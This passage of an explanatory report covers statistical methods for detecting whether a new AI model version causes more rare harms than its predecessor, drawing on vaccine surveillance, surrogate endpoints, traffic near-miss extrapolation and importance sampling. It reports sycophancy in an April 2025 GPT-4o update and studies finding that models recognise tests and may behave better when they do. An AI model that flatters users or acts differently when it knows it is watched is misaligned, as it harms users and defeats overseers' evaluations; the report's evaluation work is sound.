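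### Separate rules for rollback and release

The developer could decide in advance to withdraw the new version as soon as this score reaches 20. If the new version is twice as dangerous as the old one, the score reaches 20 after about 55 harms on average, but how long that takes depends on the new version's share of the traffic.

| Share of traffic on the new version | Average time to detect a doubling | Extra harms in that time |
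|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 weeks | 9 |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 10 |
| 50% | 5 days | 18 |

The figure of 55 harms is for an equal split. If the new version gets a smaller share of traffic, the comparison needs more harms in total, most of them from the predecessor. Raising the new version's share from 1% to 10% is clearly worthwhile, because it saves 15 weeks and leads to about one more dangerous answer. Raising it further to 50% is a harder choice. At an equal split, a version four times as dangerous as its predecessor would reach the limit in little more than a day.

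A score that never reaches 20 doesn't show that the new version is acceptable. The rule is designed to detect a doubling, and the score will usually drift downwards if the true ratio is below about 1.4. To show non-inferiority, the developer needs a separate score, whose starting assumption is that the new version is worse by the margin.

With a margin of 1.5 and equal traffic, the probability that a given harm comes from the new version is 0.6 if that version is exactly at the margin and 0.5 if the two versions are equally safe. A harm from the predecessor therefore multiplies the second score by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and a harm from the new version multiplies it by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The developer declares the new version non-inferior when this score reaches 20. A version at or beyond the margin has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that score.

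The table turns both rules into counts for an equal split.

| Harms so far, both versions | Roll back if the new version caused at least | Declare non-inferior if it caused at most |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 50 | 34 | 20 |
| 100 | 63 | 47 |
| 150 | 93 | 75 |
| 200 | 122 | 102 |

With the earlier counts of 10 and 14, the rollback score is 0.97 and the non-inferiority score is 0.73. Both are close to their starting values, so the developer has learned almost nothing and should continue the comparison.

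An equally safe version passes after about 150 harms on average, or three weeks, which is the same as the fixed test requires for 80% power. About 64% of equally safe versions pass by then, 80% pass within about four and a half weeks, and 10% still haven't passed after six weeks. These longer waits are the tradeoff for being able to check the results at any time. A version 20% safer than its predecessor would pass in about 11 days on average.

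If the true ratio is above about 1.2, the second score tends to fall and the version may never pass, even though it is within the margin. The developer therefore needs a final date, and should decide in advance not to fully release a version that has reached neither limit by then, so that no version can pass just by reaching the deadline.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), which includes two case studies from Netflix, also pairs a test for harm with a separate stopping rule. The rule ends the canary test when any remaining difference is too small to matter in practice. Without it, a test that can only detect differences might run forever.

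A developer whose version passes may also want to claim that it is safer. Nettiksimmons recommends testing for superiority only after non-inferiority, which keeps the overall error rate at the chosen level.

### How vaccine monitors do it

The Vaccine Safety Datalink adopted sequential tests, which factories already used to monitor production, so that its researchers could check for harm every week. The current standard is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It uses whichever risk ratio above 1 best fits the data so far, rather than testing for one particular increase, such as a doubling.

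Suppose the assistant's developer expects 50 harms and counts 70. The best-fitting ratio of actual to expected harms is 1.4, and the data are about 35 times as probable under that ratio as under no change. The limit has to be higher than 20, though, because the ratio is fitted to the same data.

*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 studies of rapid vaccine monitoring. About 61% used MaxSPRT or a close variant, and 56% looked at the data weekly. Two-thirds only looked for signals and reported no rigorous follow-up to check whether the signals were real. An AI developer can often act on a signal before explaining it, because returning users to the predecessor usually has few drawbacks, unlike withdrawing a vaccine during an epidemic.

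MaxSPRT can find real harms. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of the method on six years of records from about eight million insured Americans. It detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two negative controls, which were drugs for which the researchers expected no effect.

But many of these systems compare current events with a historical rate. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, for example, tested each month's rates against background rates. According to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, the common form of MaxSPRT assumes that the background rate is known without error. So it controls the error from repeated looks but keeps the weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison.

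Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* that the real rate of false alarms can therefore differ from the stated rate, even after adjustment for known differences between patients. They estimate the bias from negative controls and correct the test for it. The assistant's developer can easily do something similar by randomly splitting some of the predecessor's users into two groups, comparing the groups in the same way, and checking that the ratio is close to 1.

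### When the detector makes mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows about every harm. In practice, nobody can read 50 million conversations a week, so an automated detector has to find the dangerous ones. Suppose it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, which would be very good for most purposes.

Each week, the classifier flags 45 of the 50 dangerous conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones. If the number of dangerous conversations doubled, the true flags would rise to 90 and the total would go from about 50,045 to 50,090, an increase of less than 0.1%. Chance alone moves the number of false flags by about 224 in a typical week, so a chart of total flags would not reveal the doubling.

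OpenAI describes the same difficulty and compares it to medical screening. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would therefore flag about ten messages without such signs for every message that has them.

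Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this. Let f be the share of conversations that the detector flags, s its sensitivity (the share of harmful conversations it catches), and e its false-alarm rate. If π is the true share of harmful conversations, then f = sπ + e(1 − π), and solving for π gives:

π = (f − e)/(s − e)

With the figures above, the formula correctly gives one per million, but it does so by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. If the developer used a false-alarm rate of 0.1% when the true rate was 0.101%, the formula would give about 600 harms a week instead of 50. Even if the developer knew e exactly, chance variation in the false flags would give the weekly estimate a standard error of about 250 harms. The correction is therefore useless here on its own, though it works well for events that are common compared with the false-alarm rate.

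Human review solves most of the problem. If doctors check every flagged conversation and confirm only the dangerous ones, the weekly count is 45, and it would rise to 90 if dangerous conversations became twice as common. At two minutes per flagged conversation, the review would take about 1,700 hours a week, or about 40 full-time reviewers.

The developer could instead review a random fifth of the flags from each version. That keeps the ratio fair but leaves only nine confirmed harms a week. Reaching the 150 that a margin of 1.5 requires would then take about 17 weeks, compared with a little over three with full review. A better way to save work is to check all the flags with the highest detector scores and a random sample of the rest, then weight the sampled results to account for the flags left unchecked.

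The sequential scores should use only confirmed harms. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* deals with events that investigators count and later find not to be real. Adding events late doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, but removing events already counted does, unless the test corrects for it. Waiting for confirmation avoids this problem but delays a rollback by a few days.

Reviewing flagged conversations doesn't reveal the harms that the detector misses. If the detector misses the same share from both versions, the counts shrink but their ratio stays the same. The comparison is biased if the detector works less well on the new version, perhaps because that version's bad advice sounds more professional. For example, if the detector catches 90% of the predecessor's dangerous answers but only 60% of the new version's, a new version that gives dangerous answers 1.5 times as often will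 look as safe as its predecessor. To correct this, the developer has to divide each version's confirmed count by the detector's sensitivity for that version before taking the ratio.

To estimate the detector's sensitivity, reviewers need to look at conversations it did not flag. A purely random sample can show that the detector misses many harms, but if it misses only five in 50 million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. By the 3/n rule, finding none in that sample would still be consistent with up to 1,500 missed harms a week.

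Sampling from suspicious conversations works better. Suppose a looser setting of the detector flags another 500,000 conversations a week, including four of the five harms missed each week. If reviewers read a random tenth of these conversations, they will find about four harms in ten weeks, each of which represents ten missed harms. The detector will have caught about 450 in that time, so its sensitivity is probably between 88% and 96%. This estimate is usable for both versions together, but four harms are too few to show whether the detector does worse on one version than the other.

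For that comparison, the developer could take 400 known dangerous answers from each version, mix them into the stream, and see how many the detector finds. If the detector's sensitivity is 90%, the estimate for each version would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The estimate could be too high, because answers that testers provoked on purpose may be easier to spot than those that occur in ordinary use.

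### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-designed comparison can still miss a harm that nobody has thought to count. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that before release, the update's scores on offline tests generally looked good, and people seemed to like it in a small A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive signals from users.

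Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how people used the model. A flattering model can do well on all three. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training the update, and believes this probably made the problem worse. The A/B test measured something close to what the training had encouraged. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

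The harm was also common enough to detect. If 5% of the old model's answers and 10% of the new model's were sycophantic, for example, graders would need only about 340 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not yet made that research part of its release process.

After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had limited the release to 1% of users for the first few days, about 5 million of them would have had the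 update.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release for problems such as deception or unreliability based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers are not typical users, so their harm rate would be a poor estimate of everyone else's, but they may well notice kinds of harm the developer had not thought to count.

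## Using milder or more frequent events as proxies

A proxy outcome is a more frequent event or score that a developer measures in place of the rare harm. For the chat assistant, it could be a minor medical error, such as a slightly wrong dose that would do no lasting damage. Suppose the predecessor makes one minor error per 1,000 conversations, which is 1,000 times its rate of dangerous answers. The comparison needs the same number of events, but they arrive 1,000 times as fast. Ruling out a 50% increase takes 75,000 conversations per version instead of 75 million, which is half an hour of the assistant's traffic instead of three weeks. Ruling out a 10% increase takes about nine hours instead of a year.

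This works only if the link between the proxy and the harm is the same for both versions. The rate of dangerous answers equals the rate of minor errors multiplied by the number of dangerous answers per minor error, so:

harm ratio = proxy ratio × link ratio

The link ratio is the new version's number of dangerous answers per minor error, divided by the predecessor's. A proxy comparison measures only the proxy ratio and assumes that the link ratio is 1. Suppose the new version makes 20% fewer minor errors than its predecessor, but gives one dangerous answer for every 500 minor errors instead of every 1,000. The proxy ratio is 0.8 and the link ratio is 2, so the harm ratio is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6. Counting more minor errors would not reveal this increase in harm.

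An update can easily change the share of mistakes that are dangerous. If training corrects mistakes about common drugs but not about rare, riskier ones, that share will rise. The developer can't measure the share without counting dangerous answers from both versions, which takes as long as the comparison it wanted to avoid. It therefore needs some other reason to believe the share hasn't changed.

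### Formal tests of a proxy

Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a surrogate endpoint. For example, they may measure tumour growth in place of death from cancer. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal tests for surrogates to criteria that the statistician Ross Prentice published in 1989. His main criterion is that once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, they learn nothing more about the true outcome from knowing which treatment the patient had. In symbols, P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. The surrogate must also predict the outcome.

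Researchers often turn the criteria into four checks, as *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* does for a multiple sclerosis drug. The treatment must significantly improve both the outcome and the surrogate, the surrogate and outcome must be correlated, and the effect on the outcome must stop being significant after adjustment for the surrogate. These checks are of little use for an AI update. If the two versions are equally safe, there is no effect on the outcome to find, so the first check fails. When harms are few, almost any effect is non-significant after adjustment, so even a poor surrogate can pass the last check. The no-detected-harm rule has the same weakness.

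*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for drug trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that the criteria may have made people too pessimistic about whether any proxy could qualify.

Later tests of whether a surrogate is valid are less strict. One approach compares each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome across many past trials. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which researchers could conclude that the outcome had also improved. An AI developer could make the same comparison across its past releases.

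Another test, principal surrogacy, requires that the treatment not affect the outcome in patients whose surrogate it doesn't change. Doctors can't check this directly, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. An AI developer can put the same question to both versions in shadow mode, but it would still need enough dangerous answers to compare.

A high correlation across past trials isn't enough either. In *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) calculate the probability that a new treatment will move the surrogate and the outcome in opposite directions. This can happen despite a strong correlation between the two effects if both are usually small, while even a weak correlation may be safe if both are usually large. Successive AI releases often differ only slightly, so a proxy is better for detecting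 a large deterioration than for ruling out a small one.

### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the proxy, and a better proxy goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways this can happen, each of which has a counterpart in the chat assistant:

- The treatment also affects the outcome by another route. A new version might avoid dosing errors by giving vaguer answers, and so fail to tell someone with a heart attack to call an ambulance.
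- Something else causes both the proxy and the outcome. Confusing questions might produce both minor and dangerous errors, so that removing the minor ones does nothing about the dangerous ones, which could rise for an unrelated reason.
- The treatment helps the proxy in some people and harms the outcome in others. The new version might make fewer minor errors with adults but more dangerous ones with children.

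*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a perfect correlation between proxy and outcome does not prevent the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together prevent it. Better proxy values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must improve the proxy across its whole range, and among people with the same proxy value, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated. The developer can quickly check whether the proxy improves, but comparing outcomes at equal proxy values again requires counts of the rare harm. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), researchers have recently looked for conditions that are easier to check and studied how far a new trial can differ from earlier ones before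 the paradox appears.

The best-known case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats and were approved on that evidence, as Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. It enrolled only patients in whom one of the trial drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, so the treatment had succeeded by the proxy before the comparison began.

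Journal Watch reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early.

Tracking milder events would not have revealed the danger, because fainting, non-fatal rhythm disturbances and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. The investigators couldn't explain why the drugs killed people, so nobody could have predicted the failure from the mechanism.

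CAST is strong evidence against assuming that a proxy works, but it doesn't show that these drugs harm everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from a narrow, high-risk group to patients with other heart conditions. Similarly, a proxy that failed for one kind of AI update might still work for another.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

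A count of near misses leaves out how close each one came to causing harm. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values, uses that information to estimate how often events worse than any yet seen will occur.

Traffic engineers estimate the number of crashes from near misses, which they call conflicts. They film a junction and, when two vehicles' paths cross, measure the time between one vehicle leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it. A gap of zero is a crash. They keep only the gaps below a chosen threshold, such as two seconds. They then fit a curve to how quickly near misses become rarer as the gap shrinks, and extend it to zero to estimate the number of crashes.

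Beyond a high enough threshold, many distributions have approximately the same form, the generalised Pareto distribution. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives its formula, under which the chance that an event passes the threshold by more than y is:

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ makes extreme events more common, and a negative one puts a hard limit on how extreme they can get.

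Suppose a junction has 10,000 near misses a year with gaps under two seconds, and σ is 0.25 seconds. A crash lies two seconds past the threshold, so if ξ is 0, the expected number of crashes is 10,000 × e^(−8), or 3.4 a year. It rises to 28 a year if ξ is 0.1, and falls to one in about a thousand years if ξ is −0.1. By the standard formula that Zhou uses, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of near misses. With 100 near misses, the standard error is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish these three cases reliably.

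Having to estimate ξ greatly reduces how much data the method saves when comparing two versions of driving software. With a margin of 1.5, counting crashes requires about 75 crashes per version, and the driving needed to observe them would produce about 224,000 near misses if ξ = 0. Extrapolation would require about 4,900 near misses per version if the engineers somehow knew ξ exactly, but about 48,000 if they had to estimate it separately for each version. Although near misses are 3,000 times as common as crashes in this example, extrapolating with an estimated ξ reduces the required driving less than fivefold.

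The method fits each version's tail separately, so it doesn't assume that the same share of near misses become crashes under both versions. But it assumes that crashes continue the same pattern as near misses, so, like injury counts, it could miss failures that are severe from the start.

### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

A language model's answer is either harmful or not, so it is less obvious how to measure a near miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the probability p that any single response to a given query shows the harmful behaviour. A query with p = 0.01 usually gets a safe answer, but it is much closer to harm than one with p = 0.000001.

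One forecasting method starts with the probability p that each test query produces a harmful response. It converts each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores. On a chart of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, the points often lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger set is to produce a harmful response.

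For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing harm and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast chance of harm is then about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000, 13% for the worst in 100,000 and 26% for the worst in a million.

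Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, although many of the probabilities were tiny. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

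These forecasts are useful for warning that a behaviour unseen in testing may appear after release, but they are far too imprecise to show that a new version is at most 1.5 times as dangerous as the old one. In a related test, Jones and colleagues forecast which of two models would write the more effective attack on a fixed budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true difference was more than a hundredfold, they were right 79% of the time.

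The method also assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. The paper shows that random error usually pushes the forecast up, while a curved tail can push it either way. The forecast will also be too low if real use contains a rare kind of dangerous prompt that the test set lacks. The assistant's developer would face this problem if, say, one real question in ten million concerned an unusual drug interaction and the test set included no such questions.

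Zhou's experiment is closer to a comparison of versions. He measured how toxic a small model's answers were, with and without random noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the estimates of the tail shape ξ were far apart, differing by 0.28, and a standard check of the fit revealed no problem. With 30,000 prompts, they differed by only 0.009. He calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 answers beyond the threshold from each version. Even a difference of 0.1 can matter a lot, as the junction example showed.

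*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which covers twelve models, found that estimates of rare behaviour varied substantially with the prompts as well as the model. A developer should therefore test both versions on the same prompts, drawn from recent use.

### Proxies used for AI systems

Developers and regulators mostly use simpler proxies, and each can improve without any fall in the harm.

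| Proxy | How it can improve while the harm does not |
|---|---|
| Disengagements (a safety driver takes over from the car) | The company tests on easier roads or tells drivers to intervene less |
| Hard braking | The car brakes more gently, or fails to notice hazards |
| Milder policy violations | Training removes the violations that graders easily recognise |
| Refusals of dangerous requests | The model refuses familiar wordings but answers unfamiliar ones |
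| Benchmark scores | The model learns the style of the test, or behaves better when it recognises one |

Disengagement counts are a fair comparison only if safety drivers apply the same standard to both versions. They are also no longer available once a company removes the safety driver, which is when the software's failures matter most. Hard-braking counts can make the safer version look worse, because it may brake hard for hazards that the other version fails to detect.

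Of the five, milder violations are probably the most useful for the chat assistant, because they can come from the same kinds of conversation as the harm. But they become less useful if the developer trains the model to reduce them. This happened with user ratings in the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had used them both to train the model and to judge it. Schwarzer and Niekum similarly warn about training on a risk score. In one of their experiments, the score measured only whether a model would reveal a password at the start of its reply. In a separate check of about 8,000 replies, the untrained model leaked the password in 388, and 170 of those leaks came later in the reply. The trained model leaked it in none, so the improvement was real, but the score alone could not have shown that.

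Refusal rates usually come from one answer per request, which can hide large differences. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on several small models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Ordinary rewording also mattered, and in one case the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. For the chat assistant, refusal rates have a more basic flaw as a proxy, because most dangerous medical advice probably comes in reply to ordinary questions that the assistant should answer.

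An OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), compared benchmark scores with models' behaviour after release. The benchmarks used difficult prompts, collected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. For kinds of misbehaviour whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the scores predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Replaying ordinary conversations through the new model predicted the direction 92% of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour. Both figures are rough because they come from only a few releases, but the gap is large. One likely reason is that prompts chosen for an old model's failures are poor predictors of a new model's failures.

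Models may also recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. In two groups of alignment tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. If a new version is better at recognising tests, its score can improve without any improvement in its behaviour with users.

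Developers sometimes justify a benchmark by chaining proxies, for example by showing that it predicts minor errors and that minor errors predict dangerous ones. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that both findings can be sound without supporting the conclusion that the benchmark predicts dangerous errors. If the benchmark correlates at 0.6 with minor errors, and minor errors correlate at 0.6 with dangerous ones, the benchmark's correlation with dangerous errors could still be as low as −0.28.

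### Checking a proxy against past releases

The best evidence for a proxy is a record of correct predictions. For each past release, the developer would calculate the proxy ratio before release and compare it with the ratio of dangerous answers measured afterwards. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the live rates, which prevents a developer from choosing whichever proxy happened to fit. They also used the same automated graders before and after release.

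The live harm ratio should be measured with a concurrent control where possible. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within a release than between successive releases, partly because of other changes such as new system instructions. A before-and-after comparison could therefore make a proxy look better or worse than it is.

A short record of correct predictions is weak evidence that a proxy works. A useless proxy would correctly predict the direction of at least eight out of ten changes in the harm rate about 5.5% of the time by chance. The record also leaves out versions the developer never released because they did badly on the proxy, so it can't show whether those versions would have been harmful.

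The size of the proxy's past errors matters more than how often it moved in the same direction as the harm, because the size determines how strict the proxy's margin should be. Suppose that across past releases, the differences between the harm ratio and the proxy ratio had a standard deviation of 0.26 on the logarithmic scale. If each harm ratio came from about 75 dangerous answers per version, chance in those counts alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.16. Variances add, so the relationship between the proxy and the harm itself varies with a standard deviation of about √(0.26² − 0.16²), or 0.20.

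To be 95% confident that the harm ratio is below 1.5, the developer would need a proxy ratio below e^(0.405 − 1.645 × 0.20), or about 1.08, where 0.405 is the logarithm of 1.5. If the link varied by 0.30 instead of 0.20, the limit would be 0.92, and the new version would have to make at least 8% fewer minor errors than its predecessor to support the claim that dangerous answers had not risen by half. Both limits assume that the next update resembles past ones, which would be hard to defend for a version with a new ability, such as reading photographs of prescriptions.

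## Using simulation and replayed cases

A developer can observe more cases of the harm itself, rather than relying on a proxy, by running both versions on recorded or simulated use. Users never see the outputs, so the developer can run as many cases as it can pay for and choose which ones to run. But the results are reliable only to the extent that the simulation resembles real use.

### Running both versions on the same cases

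In a paired test, both versions face the same cases, as they do in shadow mode. A case that both versions handle safely, or in which both cause harm, doesn't help to show which version is worse. Let a be the probability that only the new version causes harm in a case, and b the probability that only the old version does. The difference between the two harm rates is a − b, and the variance of its estimate from N cases is:

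(a + b − (a − b)²)/N

If each version ran on its own N cases, the variance of the estimated difference in harm rates would be about (p_new + p_old)/N, where p_new and p_old are the two versions' harm rates. Harms that both versions cause are counted twice in this variance, but they don't add to the paired variance, where both versions run on the same cases.

Suppose the assistant's developer replays 50 million conversations through both versions. The old version gives 50 dangerous answers and the new one gives 55, with 40 conversations in which both fail. The new version alone fails in 15 conversations and the old version alone in 10, so the difference is 5 harms, with a standard error of √25, or 5. If each version had run on separate conversations, the standard error would have been √105, or about 10. The estimated rate ratio is 1.1 in both designs, but its upper 95% bound is about 1.29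 with pairing and 1.52 without. With a margin of 1.5, the new version therefore passes only in the paired design.

Reviewers can also read the 15 new failures, which may all concern a group that the totals hide, such as small children.

Pairing helps much less if the harm is largely random. Language models usually generate their answers partly by chance, so the same version can answer the same question safely on one run and dangerously on the next. Suppose the 50 dangerous answers a week come from 5,000 risky conversations, each with a 1% chance of going wrong. Two identical versions would both answer dangerously in only about one conversation every two weeks, instead of 40 a week, and pairing would barely reduce the variance. The developer would do better to run those 5,000 conversations many times with each version.

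Randomness also makes it misleading to test a new version only on the predecessor's recorded failures. If the developer reran the unchanged predecessor on the 50 conversations that went wrong, it would expect 0.5 dangerous answers, which would look like a 99% improvement. The developer should choose cases without regard to how they turned out and generate new answers from both versions.

A related design can reduce the number of new patients needed for clinical trials of medical AI. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that flag high-risk patients for extra screening or treatment. If the old and new systems flag the same patient, the patient gets the same care under either, so researchers can reuse the outcome from the old system's trial. They need to recruit new patients mainly where the systems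 disagree. In simulated breast cancer screening trials, this cut recruitment by 46.6%.

The saving depends on how often the systems agree. In six comparisons, the older system had also flagged between 2.5% and 64.8% of the patients the newer one ranked in the top 5% for risk. The method assumes that patients, care and outcome definitions stay the same between trials. It could suit an AI system that approves or refuses prescriptions, but it is less suited to chat assistants, because two versions rarely give the same answer word for word.

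### Testing dangerous situations more often

A tester needs to observe about 100 harms to estimate a harm rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate. If harm occurs once per million runs, that takes about 100 million ordinary runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice, then reweighting the results to match their real frequency.

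Let P(x) be the share of real use that situation x makes up, and h(x) the chance of harm in it. The overall harm rate p is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all situations. If the tester instead gives situation x a share Q(x) of the runs, the same sum becomes:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The tester can therefore draw situations from Q and weight each harm by P(x)/Q(x). The average weighted count is an unbiased estimate of p, provided Q(x) is above zero wherever harm can occur.

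Suppose all of the assistant's dangerous answers come from questions about drug doses for infants, which make up one conversation in 10,000. Suppose also that the assistant gets 1% of these questions dangerously wrong. The harm rate is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one per million. The developer runs only these questions and counts each harm as 1/10,000 of a harm. After n runs, the relative standard error of the estimated harm rate is √((1 − 0.01)/(0.01 × n)), which falls to 10% when n is 9,900. Those runs would produce about 99 dangerous answers, and 99/9,900 × 1/10,000 gives one per million.

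The saving is just as large when comparing versions. With a margin of 1.5, the developer would need about 7,500 runs per version instead of 75 million conversations. Misjudging how often parents ask about doses also wouldn't matter much, because the error would change both harm rates by the same factor and so wouldn't change their ratio.

The estimate covers only the situations on the developer's list. If unlisted situations contribute another harm per million, the true rate is two per million and the estimate is half the true rate. The calculated standard error is still 10%, and further runs of the infant questions would reduce it without correcting the estimate. The ratio between the two versions' harm rates can also be wrong. If the new version is unchanged on infant doses but twice as dangerous in the unlisted situations, the true ratio is 1.5, but the estimated ratio is still 1.

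Adding some ordinary runs makes the estimate unbiased again, meaning that its errors average out over many repetitions of the test. But the developer runs the test only once, and a single estimate can still be far from the true rate. Suppose the developer adds 10,000 ordinary runs from outside the list. There is a 99% chance that they contain no harm and the estimate stays at one per million, which is half the true rate. There is a 1% chance that they contain a harm, which adds 100 per million and makes the estimate about 50 times too high.

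A larger ordinary sample can put a limit on the harm from unlisted situations. By the 3/n rule, 3 million ordinary runs without harm would show that these situations contribute less than about one harm per million runs. That is 300 times as many runs as were needed for the infant questions, but far fewer than 100 million.

### Adversarial traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used importance sampling to test driverless cars. They based simulated traffic on recordings of human driving and trained an AI system to control the vehicles around the car under test. Those vehicles behave normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them is more likely than a human driver to do something dangerous, such as cut in front of the test car. If human drivers would cut in at such a moment once in 10,000 times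 and the simulated driver does so once in 10, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Training such a system is hard because very little of what happens in ordinary traffic is relevant to crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments, 99.3% of the training data in one experiment, so that the system learned only from moments when a crash was possible.

The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%. For the last two rows, a real car drove around a test track while its computer received the positions of virtual vehicles.

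| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

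On the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary simulated tests as a check. The car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated tests, about 20,000 times as often as in the ordinary ones, but the two rates agreed after weighting. The urban track results have no such check, because nobody ran the 21 million ordinary tests there. An estimate from 117 tests could also miss a rare kind of crash with a large weight.

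Comparing two versions needs more precision than 30%. For an equally safe version to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1.5, the highway test would need about 230,000 runs per version, about 2,000 times fewer than ordinary simulation would need. The same adversarial traffic, without retraining, also gave accurate results for a second driving model, which matters if the developer wants to use one test for successive releases. A release with an entirely new weakness might be harder to test, because the traffic would seldom trigger that weakness.

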